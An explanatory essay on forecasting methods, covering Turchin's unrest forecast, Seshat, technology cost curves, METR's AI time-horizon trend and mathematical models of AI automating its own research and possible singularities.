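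### The forecast for 2020

In February 2010, *Nature* published a short letter from Turchin in response to other experts' hopes for science in 2020. Turchin warned that the coming decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, citing stagnating wages, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. These trends had all changed direction in the 1970s. Turchin added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. Turchin did not think instability was inevitable, and wrote that societies had averted such crises before.

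The decade ended much as Turchin had warned in the letter. Polls suggested that at least 15 million Americans joined protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, and some of the protests turned into riots. In January 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result of the presidential election. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev had checked the forecast against an international database in 2020 and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other European countries.

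Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast ten years ahead, when a simple extrapolation of recent American unrest would have suggested a fairly calm decade. But he did not define in the letter how much unrest would count as a success, or how close to 2020 it had to occur. The pandemic, which was not part of the theory or the letter, may also have made the unrest of 2020 worse. And if protest increased in many countries at once, shared causes such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones might explain more of it than the number of American lawyers whose ambitions were frustrated.

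How much the outcome should change someone's mind about the theory depends on how likely the outcome was anyway. Suppose a sceptic in 2010 gave the theory a 20% chance of being right, and put the chance of serious unrest around 2020 at 80% if the theory was right and 40% if it was wrong. The unrest should then raise the sceptic's confidence in the theory to 33%. That is a worthwhile gain from one forecast, but the sceptic should still think the theory is probably wrong.

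The forecast of 2020 may have depended little on wages, elites or debt. Anyone who noticed peaks in 1870, 1920 and 1970 could have predicted another in 2020 by adding 50 years. That rule had already failed once in four tries, because Turchin's data on American political violence since 1780 show no peak around 1820. To test the stress index, researchers would need to publish its values for many countries in advance and see whether the countries with the highest values then had the most unrest.

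### Where large states arose

In 2013, Turchin and colleagues simulated the growth of large states in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. According to Air & Space Magazine's *3,000 Years of Human History, Described in One Set of Mathematical Equations*, they divided the land into squares and recorded each square's habitat and elevation, and whether people farmed there in 1500 BC. They placed horse-based military technology next to the grasslands of central Asia, where people had probably first domesticated horses, and let it spread from square to square. States could conquer their neighbours, and larger states were more likely to win.

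The theory behind the simulation is that large societies need institutions that take substantial resources to maintain, such as those that make strangers cooperate. Without the threat of war, people let these institutions decay and the state breaks up. Intense warfare should therefore produce large states, and in the simulation warfare was most intense where horses had arrived.

The team then compared the simulated empires with those in historical atlases. The model accounted for 65% of the variation between places in how often large states had existed, while a version without warfare and military technology accounted for 16%. The full model's typical error was 41% smaller than the error from assigning every square the average, and the reduced version's was only 8% smaller.

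This is an impressive fit for a model with so few ingredients, but it isn't a forecast, because the team knew the map before they built the simulation and chose where the horses would start. Many large empires arose near the grasslands, so anything that spread outwards from there would have improved the fit. The drop from 65% to 16% shows that this model's fit depends on warfare, but a model in which trade or ironworking spread along the same routes might have done as well. There are also far fewer independent cases than squares, since the Roman Empire alone fills hundreds of them.

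The simulation would be more convincing if it matched the history of a new region without changes to its parameters. Turchin's team hoped to extend it to pre-Columbian North America. People there had no horses, so cavalry could not explain a good fit.

### Can one number describe a society?

Seshat, a databank of past societies that Turchin helped to found, allowed a larger test of whether societies can be described simply. In 2018, Turchin and dozens of colleagues published an analysis of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures of social complexity, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. A single weighted average of the nine, chosen to capture as much of the difference between societies as possible, accounted for about 77% of the variation.

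If this result is reliable, a modeller could replace nine variables with one and lose fairly little. It means that the measures rise and fall together. When nine measures all have the same correlation c with one another, the share that one dimension captures is

(1 + 8c)/9

A correlation of 0.74 is enough to give 77%. Such correlations are unsurprising, because a state with millions of subjects can hardly collect taxes without officials, records and roads.

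The share also depends on which measures the researchers include. If they added three unrelated to the first nine, perhaps the status of women, the frequency of famine and the freedom to criticise rulers, the same dimension would capture only 58% of the variation. The finding is therefore about the size and administration of states, and other things people value in a society could vary independently of these.

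The remaining 23% may matter too. In 2020, Jaeweon Shin, David Wolpert and colleagues used the same data to report that societies tended to grow in size first, then improve their writing, money and record-keeping, and only then grow much larger. A model with a single number for complexity would leave out that sequence and the possibility that a society stops growing because it cannot process enough information.

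Another dispute concerned how to treat missing historical evidence. In 2019, many of the same researchers used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues checked the data and found that about 60% of the entries on such gods were missing. The original team had treated these gaps as evidence that the belief was absent.

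Treating missing evidence as evidence of absence largely determined the result. Societies without writing tend to be small and leave few traces of what they believed. Under this assumption, moralising gods seem to appear soon after writing does, even where people had worshipped them for centuries. When Beheim and colleagues dropped the assumption, the conclusion no longer held. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021. The original team later published a new analysis that, in its view, supported the same conclusion.

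The mistake does not directly affect the finding about complexity, because the earlier study filled gaps in its data with statistical estimates instead of zeros. But such estimates rely on correlations between the variables, so they are not independent evidence that the variables are correlated.

Even a perfect databank of this kind would have limited value for forecasting modern societies. Wolpert and Harper (2025) point out in *The Computational Power of a Human Society* that Seshat's data end by 1900 at the latest and that its designers did not intend it to describe industrial societies. Its measures of writing and money, for example, would barely differ between 1950 and 2026.

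### Did the added variables improve the forecasts?

None of the comparisons of World3 with later data included a simple benchmark, though such benchmarks have beaten many complex methods in forecasting contests. For population, the variable that World3 fits best, one simple benchmark assumes the same increase every year. In 1970 there were about 3.7 billion people, and the number was rising by about 75 million a year. At that pace it would have reached 7.9 billion in 2026, only 5% below the actual 8.3 billion. Few people in 1970 would have chosen that rule over steady growth of 2% a year, which gives 11 billion. Still, a good fit to population is no evidence that World3's other 400 numbers helped.

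The benchmark for forecasts of unrest is the 50-year rule, which gave the same date as Turchin's longer argument. The extra variables in his argument added an explanation and a list of things a government could change to avoid a crisis. These could be more useful than the date if the explanation is right.

World3's extra variables arguably made its forecasts worse. Its creators needed to include resources and pollution because they thought these would end growth. But they had to guess how strong the effects of each would be at levels nobody had seen, and the 1992 baseline run predicted a fall in food per person that didn't happen. In Kremer's much smaller model of population and technology, published a year later, rising incomes explain the slowdown in population growth, which is consistent with events so far.

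Large models do not always forecast badly. As American Scientist points out, climate models resemble World3 in structure, with stocks, flows, feedback loops and horizons of several decades. But hundreds of scientists have worked on climate models, and they can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation instead of inferring it from a single history of the climate. The MIT team had no comparable way to measure how much of its capital an industrial society would spend on mining once 70% of its resources were used up.

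## Forecasting technologies from their past rates of improvement

Researchers have only one world history to test models against, but they have yearly unit costs for dozens of technologies. They can therefore run thousands of hindcasts of those costs and measure the errors. These hindcasts are the best evidence that a forecaster can do well with one or two variables and without knowing about the inventions behind the cost changes.

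### Two laws of falling costs

Researchers have extended Moore's law, originally an observation about transistors on chips, to any technology whose cost changes by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = c₀ × e^(μt)

Here c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper.

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

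cost = b × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, b is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast costs fall. Suppose a company has made 1,000 batteries, the latest one cost $100, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Battery number 2,000 then costs $80, number 4,000 costs $64 and number 8,000 costs $51. The value of w is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. The millionth battery costs about $11.

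Under Moore's law, costs fall with time whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law a government could make batteries cheaper sooner by buying more of them, provided that production causes the fall in cost.

The two laws give the same forecast if production grows exponentially. If the company's cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, or a constant 10.6% a year, as in Moore's law. The forecasts diverge if production stops growing. If the company kept making the same number of batteries each year, the next three doublings would take about 3, 6 and 12 years. After 20 years, the cost would be about half its starting level under Wright's law and about a tenth under Moore's law.

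### Thousands of hindcasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. In their hindcasts, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law a close second. The two laws were hard to tell apart because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

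Formulas with more variables did worse. One that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another, which used both annual and cumulative production, was among the worst at long horizons, probably because it had an extra parameter to estimate. The choice of law mattered little, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

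*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over Moore's law, and when one law badly overestimated or underestimated a cost, the other usually did too. Production data add little to cost forecasts for these technologies, but only while production keeps growing exponentially.

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

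y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and continue the average change over the past m years. For a forecast τ years ahead,

average of (error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, estimated from the same m years. The fraction in front is close to 1 unless the record is very short. The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend with limited data. With 16 years of data, the two terms are 4 and 1 for a forecast four years ahead, 16 and 16 for one 16 years ahead, and 32 and 64 for one 32 years ahead. Far enough into the future, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend exactly.

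Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that the formula assumes independent shocks, whereas years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. They added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the observed errors, so the overall size of the errors doesn't test the corrected formula. The fit across horizons is more impressive, because a single value worked for nearly all 20 of them.

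They then forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Their corrected formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 either way, and a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 modules were selling for around 10 cents per watt, already below the central forecast for 2030 but within the 95% range for 2024.

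### Solar power and the energy models

Most official projections of solar costs came from much larger models, which represent the whole energy system and inform international climate policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

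Over the decade, the average projection implied that the cost of solar power would fall by 23%, but it fell by about 80%. A forecast that continued solar power's long-run decline of about 10% a year would have predicted a fall of 65%, which is still too small but much closer.

The large models failed even though many of them included Wright's law. A model that minimises the cost of an energy system, and takes future falls in the cost of solar power into account, may add panels faster than any real industry could build them. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of construction and set floors below which costs could not fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Like the MIT team with World3, the modellers had to guess the strength of limits that nobody had measured.

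The comparison makes the simple method look somewhat better than it is. The modelling teams called their results projections, not intending them as forecasts, and their figures for fossil fuels were better. Way and colleagues' hindcasts with Wright's law also used the actual amount of solar power that people later installed, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict. The use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating one.

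### Failures leave short records

Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken records, so their database leaves out early failures almost by definition. A technology that its makers abandon after four years, for example, has too little data to be included.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, removing 13 of 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included petrol, maize and nuclear electricity (whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data). This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they based the decision on each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts would then predict, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

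Suppose 100 technologies get cheaper for five years, after which 60 keep getting cheaper and 40 stall. If a database includes only the 60, a forecast that the trend will continue looks reliable. A forecaster who makes the same forecast for new technologies with five-year records will be too optimistic 40% of the time.

According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. It is also hard to predict which technologies will succeed when they have no track record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly at this.

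AI has a clear record of improvement, so it would pass Farmer and Lafond's filter. But people study its trend closely because it has been so fast, and when people choose a trend for its speed, some of that speed is probably due to luck that will not last.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

To extend a trend for AI, a forecaster needs something to measure. A watt of solar capacity was the same in 1980 as in 2020, but intelligence has no such unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so one more point does not always mean the same amount of improvement.

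The most widely used attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results, which in simplified form is

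chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off with length. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, since the model usually finishes several times faster. The model also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well.

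When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's November 2026 update.

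| Model | When METR's estimate appeared | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, METR's David Rein discusses what the time horizon for Opus 4.5 means. In a rough hindcast from that horizon, the long-run doubling time of 210 days gives about 16 hours a year later, and the recent doubling time of 135 days gives about 31 hours. The actual figure was around 40 hours, so both trends were too slow, though the recent one was closer.

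An expert who adjusted the trend by judgement was also too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

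A shrinking doubling time means that growth has been faster than exponential. Growth may keep speeding up, or it may have sped up once and settled at a new rate, and a few years of data are not enough to tell which. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but most of the acceleration came later. If the horizon did follow a hyperbola to infinity, models would complete half of the tasks at every length, but their intelligence would not necessarily be unlimited.

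### When the tasks became too short

Since the start of 2026, METR's tasks have been too short to measure the best AI models reliably. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. By February, METR (2026) reported that even the larger set was "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

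With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. When METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less (METR, March 2026). *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks determined much of the trend in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

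The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Growth remained fast on the new set, which makes it less likely that the acceleration was an artefact. But the estimates before and after November come from different tasks, so they do not form one continuous series.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic graph shifts but keeps its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes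 the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

However, tasks that take humans ten times as long may not always be harder for an AI system by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly through the easier range even if the pace of underlying progress stayed the same.

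### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is a matter of judgement. The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

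*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a constant gap the horizon for real work would grow at the same exponential rate as the benchmark horizon, about 18 months behind it. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which would mean that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence for this, but predicting effects on research requires the trend in real work, which has a much shorter record than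 the benchmark trend.

### What a capability trend leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show how much people will use AI. The costs of solar and wind power have both fallen by roughly 10% a year for several decades, but their use has grown at very different rates. By Way and colleagues' figures, the world's energy from solar panels grew by 44% a year over 30 years, a 56,000-fold increase, while its energy from wind grew by 23% a year, a 500-fold increase.

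A model's value to its user also depends on things the time horizon does not measure, such as how long its work takes to check. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, meaning it has a 50% chance of correctly doing a task that takes a person eight hours. If the person can check the result in one hour, and does the task from scratch when the model has failed, the average time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, which saves three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, one more than doing the task without the model.

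A technology can also spread quickly without making its producers rich. In 2024 the world installed more solar panels than in any previous year, but several of the largest Chinese manufacturers made heavy losses because competition had pushed prices so low. AI companies could face the same problem if rivals match each improvement within months, and customers would then get most of the benefit.

The effects on society depend even more on factors that the trend doesn't measure. Many of METR's tasks are in cybersecurity, where a model's ability to find a hole in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief. We can't predict whether the bank or the thief will use that ability first from a forecast of when time horizons will reach a month.

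## Equations for AI that improves AI

Extending a trend in AI capability doesn't account for AI systems taking over the research that improves them. If they did, each improvement would speed up the research that leads to the next. Computer scientists wrote equations for this feedback loop four decades ago, and economists have recently added a fuller account of how research works.

### When each doubling halves the next wait

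Ord describes a simple version of Solomonoff's 1985 model. Computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. Once they have doubled the speed of computers, they run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the following one six months. The waits add up to

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, as in the case r = 2 of the equation dA/dt = kA^r.

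In the model, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes one minute, which is too short to design and build a faster chip. The model also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, although keeping Moore's law going has required more and more researchers.

### Harder ideas and crowded laboratories

Economists usually describe research with an ideas production function, which gives the speed of technological progress from the number of researchers and the technology they already have. Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995:

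dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one.

The parameter λ measures crowding. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

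The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Jones explained steady growth by a steady rise in their number. The growth rate stays constant if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when

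growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If λ/β is 0.5, for example, technology grows by 2% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Dividing a technology's past growth rate by the growth rate of its research workforce gives an estimate of λ/β.

AI could change this because the number of researchers would depend on the technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers of a given ability can run on a given amount of computing power. With computing power C, there are CA of them. Putting CA in place of L gives

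dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

The exponent r is now 1 + λ − β. If C stays fixed, A has a singularity when λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold, starting with a doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling of A | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
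|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth | 2.6 months | 14 months |
| Tenth | 4 weeks | 39 months |
| First ten together | 28 months | 15 years |

A becomes infinite after 32 months in the case on the left, while in the case on the right it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so that alone does not rule out an explosion.

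Ord points out that this kind of equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because each AI researcher stays equally able however large A becomes. Ord suggests treating the result as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### What the current estimates imply

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how fast progress could accelerate if AI systems did all AI research. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

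With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

The 17 months start when AI systems have taken over all of the research, and the figure holds only if nothing else limits progress. The estimates of λ/β are also very uncertain. Their 90% intervals in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, and only the third interval lies entirely above 1.

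A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. The ratio λ/β may be more reliable than λ, because when technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the data determine the ratio but not the two parameters separately. If λ is 1 and the ratio is right, β is 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, but the same calculation gives 23 months instead of 17.

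Chan and colleagues explain why the ratio could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. If computing power stopped growing, the true ratio would be lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make the ratio too low.

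The measures are rough as well. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers. They also measured efficiency in training AI systems, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on efficiency in running them.

### Several kinds of research feeding one another

Improvements in software and chips can together produce a singularity even when software improvements alone would not. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and those chips can run more AI researchers to improve both. Suppose software and chips follow the same equation, each with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 1, and AI systems do the research in both. If only software improves, r is 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6, and growth keeps slowing. If chips improve at the same pace, computing power doubles each time software efficiency doubles, so the number of AI researchers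 quadruples. Then r is 1 + 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, and there is a singularity.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors. The model contains a technological loop, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

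They then ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5% of research in other sectors was automated. The simulation assumes these levels of automation and does not predict when software research will be fully automated.

In theory, the network makes an explosion easier to reach, because no single sector needs a λ greater than its β. But it also includes physical industries, which can take much longer to improve than software. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a laboratory can start using a better program the same day.

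### Real loops take time

A continuous equation assumes that every improvement starts to speed up research immediately. Ord objects that an AI system cannot help build its successor until developers have finished training it. The generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, can be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for designing a better training process, and decades for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

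If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and each six-month round adds A² to it. A then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, more than three million. Growth is superexponential, but A is finite at every date. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after six months.

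Ord proves a theorem for loops whose generation time can change. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Then A has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Solomonoff's model meets both conditions because its waits halve each time. The roboticist Hans Moravec later studied what happens if computers improve more slowly. If the nth generation of computers is only n times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the waits add up to 3.3 years.

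Under the theorem, the length of the rounds matters far more than the size of the gains. If rounds shorten fast enough, A becomes infinite even if each round adds the same small amount; otherwise, no gain per round is large enough to make A infinite. Since every loop probably has some minimum length, Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity is normal. The range between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow in continuous equations but becomes very wide once loops take time.

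Whether the equations produce a singularity matters less for society than for the mathematics. Suppose each round of improvement raises A by 50%, the first takes a year, and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into ten years, at which point A is infinite. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that minimum after about nine years, and until then A grows exactly as before, rising 17,000-fold. After that, A grows exponentially by a factor of 130 a year and never becomes infinite.

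Growth can also stay modest for a long time before a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A, then by the theorem A becomes infinite after about 101 years, yet the first trillion rounds raise it by only 28. Ord does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

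Ord's analysis also explains why measurements cannot settle whether a singularity is coming. If f(A) is the speed of progress at each level of A, the time from today's level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

The answer depends on f at levels that no AI system has reached. Faster progress at a higher level can offset slow progress at a lower one. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A never becomes infinite, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola. Ord still counts measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, and would add evidence about how far the generation time can fall.

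### Infinite by one measure and ordinary by another

Even a real singularity in A might be harmless, depending on what A measures. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes in every 1,000 hours of work, and developers remove two of them each month. The average time between mistakes rises from 100 hours to 125, 167, 250 and 500, and in the fifth month it becomes infinite, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of work.

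Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description reached infinity. Physicists later found that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates. METR's time horizon could become infinite in a similar way.

Similarly, λ could exceed β, and AI software could become as efficient as physics allows, while people remained better than AI at some kinds of thinking. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, developers might not know how to train a system for other tasks.

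### A range of dates and a late alarm

The equations so far give a single date for the singularity, but discoveries come at irregular intervals. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies A by the same factor and makes the next arrive sooner on average. They took λ and β from Chan and colleagues. They stress that their results illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

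In this model, a singularity is certain if λ exceeds β and impossible otherwise, with or without randomness. But randomness has a large effect on the date, especially if progress comes in a few large steps.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 10 months |
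| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 8 days |

The last two columns describe an observer trying to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer can tell early. But if each improvement doubles A, the observer needs to see nine of them, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

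A real observer would do worse than the one in the calculation, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. Governments and outside researchers see only published papers, new products and whatever the companies choose to disclose.

The uncertainty in a forecast shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left before the singularity, even if the forecaster knows λ and β. If each improvement doubles A, the 90% range is about 6 to 20 months when the expected time left is a year, and about two to seven weeks when it is a month. If a government began preparing a response only when AI had taken over all the research, and the preparation took a year, the response would come too late 14% of the time.

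Uncertainty about the parameters matters even more than luck. Li and colleagues took one of the three intervals for λ/β, from 0.73 to 2.09, and chose a probability distribution to match it. Under this distribution, there was a 74% chance that λ exceeded β. If it did, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15% of waits were longer than five years and 7% were longer than ten. The average wait was infinite because values of λ just above β lead to extremely long waits.

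If laboratories in the model moved a constant share of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety, they would only delay the singularity. Moving half would multiply the wait by 2.6 if λ is 1.40. To turn the singularity into exponential growth, laboratories would have to move a growing share, reaching 47% when A is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level. Even then, research on overseeing AI could fall behind if finding new ideas in that field became harder quickly enough.

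### Experiments need computers

AI researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas. In the equation with CA researchers, computing power matters only because it runs the researchers. If each researcher also needs to run a certain number of experiments, researchers added to a fixed stock of computers will soon have no computing power left to test their ideas. Growth will then slow as ideas become harder to find, even if λ exceeds β.

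The outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, as measured by their elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is below 1, experiments eventually limit how fast research can advance.

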